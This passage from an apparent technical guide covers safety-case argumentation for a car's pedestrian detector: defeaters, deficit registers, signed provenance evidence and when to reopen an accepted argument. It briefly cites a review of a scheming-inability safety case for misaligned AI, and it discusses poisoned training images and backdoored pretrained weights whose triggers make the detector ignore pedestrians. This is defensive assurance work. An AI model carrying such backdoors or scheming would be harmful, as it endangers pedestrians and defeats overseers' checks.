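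*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) examines Google DeepMind's argument that a misaligned AI model would need, among other things, the stealth of a top human expert to cause severe harm. The reviewers looked for severe harm that had occurred without any stealth. In 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital deployed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market within 45 minutes, and it lost over $460 million. The reviewers concluded, without having to prove that the model was dangerous, that DeepMind had not established the need for such stealth.

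### Eliminative argumentation

Defeaters can also form the main argument. In eliminative argumentation, which Weinstock, Goodenough and Klein developed from one of Francis Bacon's ideas, the author starts with the negation of the desired claim and tries to refute it. Bloomfield and Rushby call this negation an exact defeater. They note that engineers have successfully used the method on real systems, including machine protection for CERN's Large Hadron Collider.

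For C4.5, the exact defeater is "Release 3 contains planted images that would make the detector ignore a pedestrian". The integrator lists the ways in which such images could have got in, and tries to eliminate each one:

| Possible route | Evidence against it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Someone added a folder of images from the web. | E6: 500 random images matched the cars' positions. | Eliminated for a large folder, but not for a small one |
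| Someone at the labelling company altered pixels. | E11: inspectors found nothing, but they notice few altered pixels. | Open |
| Someone walked past the cars carrying the trigger symbol. | None | Open |

The "no finding" in E11 is less reassuring now that the integrator has listed the routes. The method depends on that list being complete, and the author needs to state this as a side condition. If nobody thinks of an attack through the cars' own software, the omission will not be visible in the table.

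### Which residual doubts may remain

Bloomfield and Rushby ask authors to show, for every residual doubt, that the risk of wrongly accepting it is below a threshold of concern. The risk combines the likelihood of a wrong assessment with its worst possible consequences. They use four categories:

| Category | Meaning | Possible example for release 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Significant | One doubt alone exceeds the threshold. | The car relies on the detector in night conditions for which there are hardly any images. |
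| Minor | One doubt is below the threshold, but many like it could exceed it together. | Position logs are missing for one recording day. |
| Manageable | A class of minor doubts is below the threshold in both number and combined severity. | Logs are missing for six days, with 1% of the images between them. |
| Negligible | Many doubts of a similar kind are trivial even together. | Thousands of image headers give the wrong time zone. |

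The integrator has to eliminate or mitigate any significant doubt. At the final assessment, only negligible doubts and minor, manageable ones may remain. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of warnings from a program-analysis tool that people have to review by hand. Ten might be acceptable, but 100 would not.

The categories do not define the threshold, so the integrator must set it before classifying any doubts. Otherwise, the integrator may be tempted to choose a threshold that every existing doubt passes.

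### What an assessor can see in each approach

Assurance claim points show an assessor where the author thought confidence needed justifying and why the remaining gaps are tolerable. If a link has no claim point, the assessor cannot tell whether the author considered it obvious or overlooked it. An assessor can also miss a serious problem in long prose when the paragraph describing it ends with "acceptable".

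Defeaters make disagreement much easier to see, because an open objection blocks the claim above it and the file shows who answered earlier objections and how. But they express degree poorly. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026) points out that a qualitative defeater either refutes its target or leaves it unchanged, whereas numerical methods give graded results. Once the integrator accepts a doubt as residual, it no longer affects the logical assessment, and only the risk categories show whether several accepted doubts are serious in combination.

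Either approach can miss a cause that several doubts share, so SCSC recommends checking the whole confidence argument for uncertainties that underlie more than one line of argument.

The two approaches are compatible. Hawkins (2025), in *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, asks developers to look for significant challenges each time they add a level to the argument, instead of leaving this to a reviewer at the end. They can answer a challenge in five ways:

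- rebut it
- change the system or the argument
- add a confidence argument
- add an operational argument about how people will use the system
- plan monitoring that would reveal the problem in service

Suppose the integrator's first count found that 11 of the 30 night-time combinations had fewer than 2,000 images. The integrator had no rebuttal, so it removed those 11 combinations from the operating conditions. It then needed an operational argument that the car recognises the excluded combinations and stops relying on the detector when they occur.

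Hawkins recommends keeping defeated challenges in a separate view that readers can switch on, because showing them all in one diagram would hide the main argument. Hawkins illustrates the method with an infusion pump but does not measure whether it improves assessors' decisions. The integrator could sensibly use defeaters to find gaps, ACARP to decide which ones to close, and a register to record those that remain.

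### The deficit register

A deficit register lists every accepted gap in one place. *Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) reviews 46 papers and derives 16 criteria for documenting a doubt, including how someone found it, which component it affects, how severe it is, what risk remains and what should trigger another review. The paper tries the format on two case studies and leaves user studies for later, so the format's benefit to assessors is unproven.

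The register below has seven fields. The "why it was not obtained" field should give a reason that an assessor can dispute, such as a price or a refusal, and not just a conclusion such as "not practicable". The owner should be one person with the authority to reopen the argument. Each entry should also include a date and the version of the argument it belongs to.

| D1 | Unaudited supplier statement |
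|---|---|
| Claim affected | C3, provenance |
| What is unknown | Whether every image came from the supplier's own cars |
| Why it was not obtained | The contract gives no right to audit, and the supplier refused a request in February 2026. |
| Possible effect on a hazard | Images from elsewhere could carry a planted trigger, so that the car does not brake for a pedestrian. |
| Compensating evidence | E6: the positions of 500 random images matched logs and maps. |
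| Owner | Purchasing manager |
| Condition for reopening | The supplier corrects its statement, someone contradicts it, or the contract comes up for renewal. |

E6 could miss a small number of stray images. If a stray folder had contributed 6,000 images, a random sample of 500 would almost certainly have included at least one, but if it had contributed 250, the chance would be only 27%. The position logs also come from the supplier, so E6 protects better against mistakes than against careful fraud.

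The integrator could have avoided much of this deficit when it signed the contract. *A Framework for Determining the Sufficiency of Software Safety Assurance* (Hawkins and Kelly, 2012) gives guidance on the information software suppliers should provide to support a larger system's safety case. A dataset contract could similarly list the recording logs, filter settings and labelling records that the supplier must provide, and include a right to audit them.

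| D2 | Unknown origin of the pretrained weights |
|---|---|
| Claim affected | S2, no other data made the detector unsafe |
| What is unknown | Who trained the weights, on what data, and whether anyone planted a backdoor |
| Why it was not obtained | The uploader has not replied and has published neither the data nor the training code. |
| Possible effect on a hazard | A hidden trigger could make the detector ignore a pedestrian. |
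| Compensating evidence | E13: backdoor tests found nothing. In track tests, the separate radar triggered braking without the detector. |
| Owner | Head of machine learning |
| Condition for reopening | Someone reports a backdoor, the hub withdraws the file, or suitable weights with a documented origin become available. |

The entry does not list the matching hash from the hub's page as compensating evidence because the hash does not show who trained the weights. Backdoor tests are also weak evidence, so the entry depends mainly on the radar. If the radar cannot reliably stop the car for pedestrians at the speeds covered by the operating conditions, this doubt is significant, and the integrator must replace the weights before release.

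| D3 | Rare poisoning below the sampling limit |
|---|---|
| Claim affected | C4.5, poisoning |
| What is unknown | Whether release 3 contains a few hundred altered images or fewer |
| Why it was not obtained | Inspectors would have to examine about 34,000 images, at a cost of €68,000, and could still miss a smaller number. |
| Possible effect on a hazard | A planted trigger could make the detector ignore a pedestrian. |
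| Compensating evidence | E11: inspection and software searches found nothing. The radar tests in D2 also apply. |
| Owner | Data security lead |
| Condition for reopening | A better detection method appears, the labelling company reports a break-in, or a car misses a pedestrian for no apparent reason. |

E11 cannot fully establish C4.5, and this entry records the gap. The author could weaken C4.5 to "the listed searches found no planted images", but C1 would then no longer follow. It is better to keep the claim the argument needs and acknowledge the gap.

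| D4 | Thin coverage of night scenes |
|---|---|
| Claim affected | S1, the requirements are strict enough |
| What is unknown | How often the detector misses pedestrians on dark streets unlike those in release 3 |
| Why it was not obtained | Recording on 60 more nights takes five months and is under way. |
| Possible effect on a hazard | The detector misses a pedestrian in the dark and the car does not brake. |
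| Compensating evidence | Tests on 1,500 night images from a fourth city. Until the recording ends, the car also has a lower speed limit at night when it relies on the detector. |
| Owner | Safety manager |
| Condition for reopening | The new recordings arrive, night-time misses exceed the limit in the safety plan, or someone proposes to lift the speed restriction. |

All the night-time combinations still in the operating conditions have at least 2,000 images, so C4.2 is true. But suppose the cars recorded all their night images on only 22 evenings. A car waiting at a junction can produce hundreds of frames of the same few people, and a detector learns much less from 2,000 such images than from 2,000 separate encounters. The deficit is therefore in the requirement, which sets a minimum number of images but should also set minimums for streets, evenings and people.

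| D5 | Dependence on one signing service |
|---|---|
| Claims affected | C2, integrity, and C3, provenance |
| What is unknown | Whether anyone has misused the service to sign in another party's name |
| Why it was not obtained | The service does not let customers inspect its internal systems. The training platform supports no other service. |
| Possible effect on a hazard | Altered images or a false training record could go unnoticed and lead to a detector that misses pedestrians. |
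| Compensating evidence | The supplier also printed the hashes of its manifest and statement on a paper delivery note. |
| Owner | Security engineer |
| Condition for reopening | The service reports an incident, or an auditor finds an inconsistency in its public log. |

Someone who controlled the service could forge the supplier's manifest, the supplier's statement and the platform's record of run 5127, even though the three appear in different parts of the argument and look like separate pieces of evidence. The delivery note protects the manifest and the statement, but the platform's record has no such protection. Including the note takes almost no effort, so leaving it out would be hard to defend under ACARP.

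D1, D2 and D3 also need a joint assessment, because each could allow a planted trigger to reach the detector. Together they may exceed the threshold even if each is minor alone. D2 and D3 rely on the same radar tests as compensating evidence. If a later software update makes the radar less sensitive to pedestrians, both entries lose their strongest support, even if the images and weights haven't changed.

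## Reviewing the argument and reopening it

An argument can have a complete deficit register and still miss the most important hazard. On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan after fuel leaked onto a hot pipe, and all 14 people on board died. The aircraft had a safety case, which the official inquiry, *The Nimrod Review* (2009), called "essentially a 'paperwork' exercise" (quoted in Hawkins). The review concluded that a carefully prepared safety case would have prevented the loss.

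*Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (Haddon-Cave, 2017), a speech by the judge who led the inquiry, describes how this happened. The manufacturer wrote the safety case without involving anyone who flew or maintained the aircraft at its home base. Officials signed it off during a slide presentation. The safety case did not properly close or mitigate 40% of the risks, including the fatal one. *The Nimrod Review*, from Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, reports that the project even had an independent adviser, the defence company QinetiQ.

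Haddon-Cave also found that audits of military safety cases tended to examine process instead of substance. Signed evidence makes it easy to repeat this mistake, because an assessor can confirm that the pedestrian detector's manifest, verification log and register all exist without examining whether the car will brake for a child.

### An order for the review

1. **Read the claim before the evidence.** The assessor should write down what evidence would be convincing, and only then look at what the integrator supplied. For the claim that at most 1% of visible pedestrians lack a correct label, that would probably be an independent relabelling of a random sample. An assessor who starts with the verification log is more likely to accept it for a claim it cannot support.
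2. **Repeat the verification.** The assessor should use a separately installed program, the original files, and the signing identity in the supply contract. The integrator's log shows only what its own program reported. A repeat also shows whether anyone can still find the manifest and the exact files.
3. **Ask what would have looked different had the claim been false.** If a tenth of the pedestrians in release 3 had wrong labels, the signature would still have verified. But the relabelling team would have found about 300 errors among 3,000 pedestrians instead of 18.
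4. **Check that each deficit has an owner.** The assessor should call the owner and ask what would make them reopen the entry and when they last checked for it. If the owner has left the company, or first hears of the entry during that call, the deficit has no owner.

Hawkins also expects independent reviewers to bring counter-evidence from elsewhere and to notice assumptions that the developers never wrote down. For instance, an assessor who has worked on another vehicle might know that the same pretrained weights behaved strangely there.

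It is better for two assessors to read the argument separately before they compare notes. For *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments* (Greenwell, Knight and colleagues, 2006), two reviewers searched three published safety cases for faulty reasoning. In one, about reducing the vertical distance between aircraft over Europe, one reviewer found 15 faults and the other found 18. Both had flagged only four of the 29 different faults. Part of the difference arose because one reviewer stopped marking a repeated error after the first few instances. But each also flagged two passages as ambiguous, and they had none in common.

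Nobody has shown by experiment that this order of review works better than another. In *Safety Cases*, Habli, Alexander and Hawkins found little empirical evidence even on whether safety cases improve safety, partly because companies rarely share them and controlled comparisons are expensive. They add that this lack of evidence does not show that safety cases are ineffective. The argument for the four steps therefore rests on reasoning and on accidents such as the Nimrod's.

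### Recurring faults

The table lists four faults that are common with signed evidence. The last column gives a quick test for each.

| Fault | Sign by which to recognise it | Test |
|---|---|---|
| The integrator checked that some signature exists, but not whose. | The log contains "valid" but no expected identity. | Sign a copy of the manifest with a newly made key and see whether the procedure accepts it. |
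| An attestation about one version supports a claim about another. | The argument refers to a dataset or model by name, or as "latest", without a digest. | Compare the digest in the attestation with that of the artifact in use. |
| Several attestations have one source. | They share a signing account, a database or whole sentences, or their times are seconds apart. | Ask what single failure would make all of them misleading. |
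| A certificate stands in for an inspection. | The claim is about the images, but the evidence is about a procedure, a standard or an issuer. | Ask who looked at the images, when, and what they found. |

Verification often omits the signer's identity because many organisations treat signing as the final step. Kalu and colleagues (2024), in *An Industry Interview Study of Software Signing for Supply Chain Security*, interviewed 18 practitioners. All said their organisations signed their final products, but only three described checking signatures on any outside components. One said that colleagues signed their code changes but nobody really verified the signatures, and that little would happen if somebody stopped signing. Another knew of no customer who checked the company's signatures. The researchers recruited partly through their own professional contacts, and many interviewees worked on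 security products, so verification may be even rarer elsewhere.

Even a program that checks attestations may check too little. SLSA distinguishes between a policy that requires an expected builder and one that accepts any valid attestation. Only the first would expose a detector trained on an unapproved platform. The test with a newly made key takes a few minutes and shows which kind of policy the integrator has.

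The European air traffic case contains an example of the last fault in the table. Its claim that the design of the flight crew training was valid had four supporting statements. Greenwell and colleagues found that only one of them concerned validity. The others showed that someone had specified parts of the training. An integrator would make the same mistake by citing the supplier's written labelling procedure, or a certificate for that procedure, as evidence that the labels are correct.

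Greenwell and colleagues sorted 33 such fallacies into eight groups, so that a reviewer can start from the kind of argument at hand without learning the whole list. Three of them matter particularly for signed evidence:

- **Circular argument.** The integrator accepts the manifest because it verifies under the supplier's key, and accepts the key as the supplier's because it came in the same download as the manifest.
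- **Arguing from ignorance.** The integrator claims that the pretrained weights have no backdoor because nobody has found one. This reasoning is acceptable only after a sufficiently exhaustive search, so the assessor should ask how many deliberately planted backdoors the same tests detected.
- **Fallacious composition.** Every part has a valid attestation, so the integrator concludes that the whole is sound. The images and the training program may each be exactly as described, yet the program may read the pedestrian positions in the wrong units.

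A diagram can hide any of these. Haddon-Cave had seen GSN drawings yards long and warned that their complexity offers false comfort. He also endorsed a warning from Tim Kelly, who helped develop the notation, about claims such as "all identified hazards have been acceptably mitigated" that are supported only by a reference to a hazard log. The situation recorded in the log may be much less straightforward than the claim suggests. An assessor should open the log and read several entries in full, choosing those with the worst possible consequences.

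### How people read signatures and provenance labels

An assessor usually sees the result of a signature check as a word or a coloured mark. Experiments with the public suggest that such marks change what people believe about the content itself.

Feng et al. (2023), in *Examining the Impact of Provenance-Enabled Media on Trust and Accuracy Perceptions*, showed 595 people in the United States and Britain images and videos in a mock Twitter feed, first without provenance information and then with a label that opened a record of each item's origin and edits. Each time, participants rated on a five-point scale how much they agreed with a claim about the item.

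The records helped people recognise misleading images assembled from several originals. Belief in the claims about those images fell by 0.8 to 0.9 points. But the labels also misled people about honest content. When a claim was true, labelling the record "incomplete" (someone had edited the item without updating the record) lowered belief by 0.45 points, and labelling it "invalid" (someone had tampered with the record) lowered belief by 1.24 points.

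Some of this change could have come from seeing the posts a second time. However, Feng et al. also compared people who saw different labels on the same honest news image. Belief fell by 1.16 points more among those who saw "invalid" than among those who saw an ordinary label. Feng et al. think participants probably confused the credibility of the record with the credibility of the content. Some participants asked for green marks on trustworthy items and red marks on untrustworthy ones, although the record could not show which items were trustworthy. Participants still rated their understanding of the labels at 4.1 out of 5.

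Later experiments tested labels that disclose the use of AI, which make a simpler statement about origin:

- Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025), in *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, showed 3,861 British adults a news article about a proposed basic income. About half saw a note that ChatGPT had generated it. They rated it 0.16 points less accurate on a five-point scale, although the text was the same. The label had no significant effect on support for the policy.
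- Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025), in *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, tested labels on images in news posts with 1,354 participants. The labels reduced belief in false claims that came with AI-generated images. But participants also became more likely to believe false claims with human-made images, and less likely to believe true claims with labelled AI images.
- In *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026), researchers sometimes gave a face the wrong label. Participants' responses then matched the label better than the face's real source.

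The effects vary in size, and the participants were not safety assessors, who have more time and can ask for the underlying records. But expertise does not guarantee a correct reading. Of the 18 practitioners interviewed by Kalu and colleagues, ten considered signing strong enough on its own to guarantee provenance and seven did not. An integrator and an assessor could therefore draw different conclusions from the same green tick without noticing.

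It is sensible to replace the tick with a short statement, such as "The supplier's account signed this manifest, and all 400,001 files match it. This check did not examine the labels." If the check fails, the report should give the cause, because an expired certificate and an altered image need different responses. Assessors should also be careful with unmarked items. Participants in Höltervennhoff and colleagues' study became too trusting of unlabelled images, and an assessor could similarly assume that a claim without an entry in the deficit register has no deficits.

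### Verification summary attestations

A vehicle may contain hundreds of software components and models, each with several attestations, and few organisations can check them all. SLSA therefore offers the verification summary attestation. A verifier that the reader trusts checks the underlying attestations, decides whether they are adequate, and signs a single summary. The reader then checks only the summary. For the detector, it might look like this in simplified and invented form:

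```
subject      detector-v1.weights    sha256: e83b...51d0
verifier     integrator's release service
policy       model release policy, version 4
verified     24 April 2026, 09:30
result       PASSED
```

Relying on the verification service's summary saves a lot of work, but the summary omits most of the information an assessor needs for a review. The assessor cannot tell from "PASSED" whether the service checked the builder's identity or only looked for a valid signature. Five attestations from one account give the same result as five from independent parties. If the policy allowed a missing file list, the summary does not record that. It also does not identify the claims, so the assessor can't ask what would have looked different if one of them were false.

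The verifier also becomes an attesting party, so the assessor should ask about its competence and incentives too. Here the verifier belongs to the integrator, so the summary is a first-party statement about the integrator's own product. Even an honest, independent verifier could have signed "PASSED" for the malicious TanStack packages, because their attestations contained all the expected values.

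A summary is reasonable evidence for components that could not plausibly contribute to a hazard, such as a library that draws charts for internal reports. For the images and the weights, the assessor should obtain the policy and the original attestations, and repeat the verification. SLSA's format makes it optional for the verifier to list the attestations it used, so the integrator should require that list in its contracts. Without the list, nobody can work out which summaries to withdraw when an attestation turns out to be false.

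### Events that should reopen an accepted argument

Hawkins gives three general reasons to reopen an accepted safety case: counter-evidence, a change to the system or its use, and problems found during routine safety management. With signed evidence, the counter-evidence often comes from outside and leaves the files unchanged, so the original signature check may still succeed if repeated after any of the events below.

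| Event | Claims to reopen first | Evidence that survives |
|---|---|---|
| The supplier revokes its signing key after a theft. | Integrity, and provenance where it depends on the signed statement | The integrator's own relabelling of the images it holds |
| Someone catches the supplier in a falsehood. | Provenance, and every claim that uses the supplier's logs | The file hashes, and measurements that did not rely on the supplier |
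| The publisher withdraws the dataset. | Data quality | The record of which models trained on it |
| Researchers weaken the signature or hash algorithm. | Integrity | Dated copies of the hashes that nobody could alter |

If the supplier revokes its signing key, the integrator first needs to know why, and when a thief could first have used the key. If the key was stolen in June 2026, and a record outside the supplier's control confirms that the integrator received the manifest in March, the signature is still good evidence. A date inside the signed file is not enough, because a thief can write any date there. If the supplier cannot say when the theft happened, the integrator should compare the manifest's hash with one from another source, such as the paper delivery note.

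Some verification programs do not check for revocation, and others reject everything signed with a revoked key, including genuine files signed before the key was stolen. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) recommends testing whether a later verifier can still find and interpret the correct record after a revocation. The integrator can rehearse this by revoking a test key and asking a colleague to work out which files remain acceptable.

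**A falsehood by the attesting party.** Suppose the supplier admits inventing recording dates for a different customer's dataset. Every signature on release 3 still verifies, but the supplier's statement is now weaker evidence. If the integrator now puts the chance that the supplier would sign a false statement at 80% instead of 40%, the likelihood ratio falls from 2.4 to about 1.2, and the statement would raise a probability of 0.90 only to 0.91. The starting probability should probably fall too, since it depended partly on the supplier's reputation.

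The integrator should also look for less obvious places where the argument relies on the supplier's word. For example, it compared 500 images with position logs, but the supplier provided those logs. The relabelling report relies less on the supplier because the integrator's own team looked at the images.

The German nonprofit LAION published LAION-5B, a list of more than five billion web addresses of images with captions, in 2022. In December 2023, researchers at the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that it included links to child sexual abuse material, and LAION withdrew it. LAION reissued the dataset as Re-LAION-5B in August 2024, after removing 2,236 links that matched lists from child-protection organisations.

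The withdrawal did not alter the copies that people had already downloaded. Anyone who recorded the hashes of the original files in 2022 can check an old copy today and find that every hash matches. It is true that the files are intact and that LAION published them, but LAION has since withdrawn the dataset. A signature would not have changed this. The cleaned version's files have different hashes, so evidence about the original does not transfer to them. Replacing the files also does not alter a model already trained on the old ones.

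A verification procedure therefore needs to check whether the publisher has withdrawn the release, as well as whether the hashes match. The integrator can ask the supplier to commit in the contract to notifying customers of withdrawals, and can check the publisher's page before every training run. If a release is withdrawn, the integrator can identify the affected models from its own training records, but it has no such record for the pretrained weights.

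Confidence in a signature algorithm can fall in a day, as it did with HAWK. The integrator's response must depend on what attackers can now do. If they can forge signatures, the integrator must rely instead on a dated record of the manifest's hash, provided it kept one.

It is usually much easier to create two new files with the same hash than to create a file that matches the hash of an existing one. The easier attack does not let an outsider replace an image that they had no influence over. But a dishonest supplier could prepare two versions of an image with the same hash, have the integrator inspect one, and later substitute the other. The integrator should respond to early warnings that a hash function is weakening by computing new hashes with a stronger function while it still has good reason to trust its copies.

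Someone has to notice the events that should reopen an argument. *Confidence in Dynamic Assurance Cases* (Diemert, 2026) proposes a method in which belief in a claim depends partly on whether its evidence is still available and on live measurements from the system, so confidence can fall before the next scheduled review. Diemert evaluated the method through several analyses and one case study. An integrator could use it to lower confidence in response to revocation notices and published withdrawals, but it would not respond to a supplier's false statement that nobody had discovered.

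Once an event has reopened the argument, Hawkins recommends finding the claims, assumptions and evidence that it affects directly, and then tracing the consequences upwards. The argument may still be strong enough without the lost evidence, but the integrator should record the reasons for that judgement and have someone review them. The cars remain on the road during this work, so if the supplier's falsehood casts doubt on the night images, the integrator may need to lower the cars' speed limit at night, or stop them from relying on the detector after dark, before it knows whether the images are bad.
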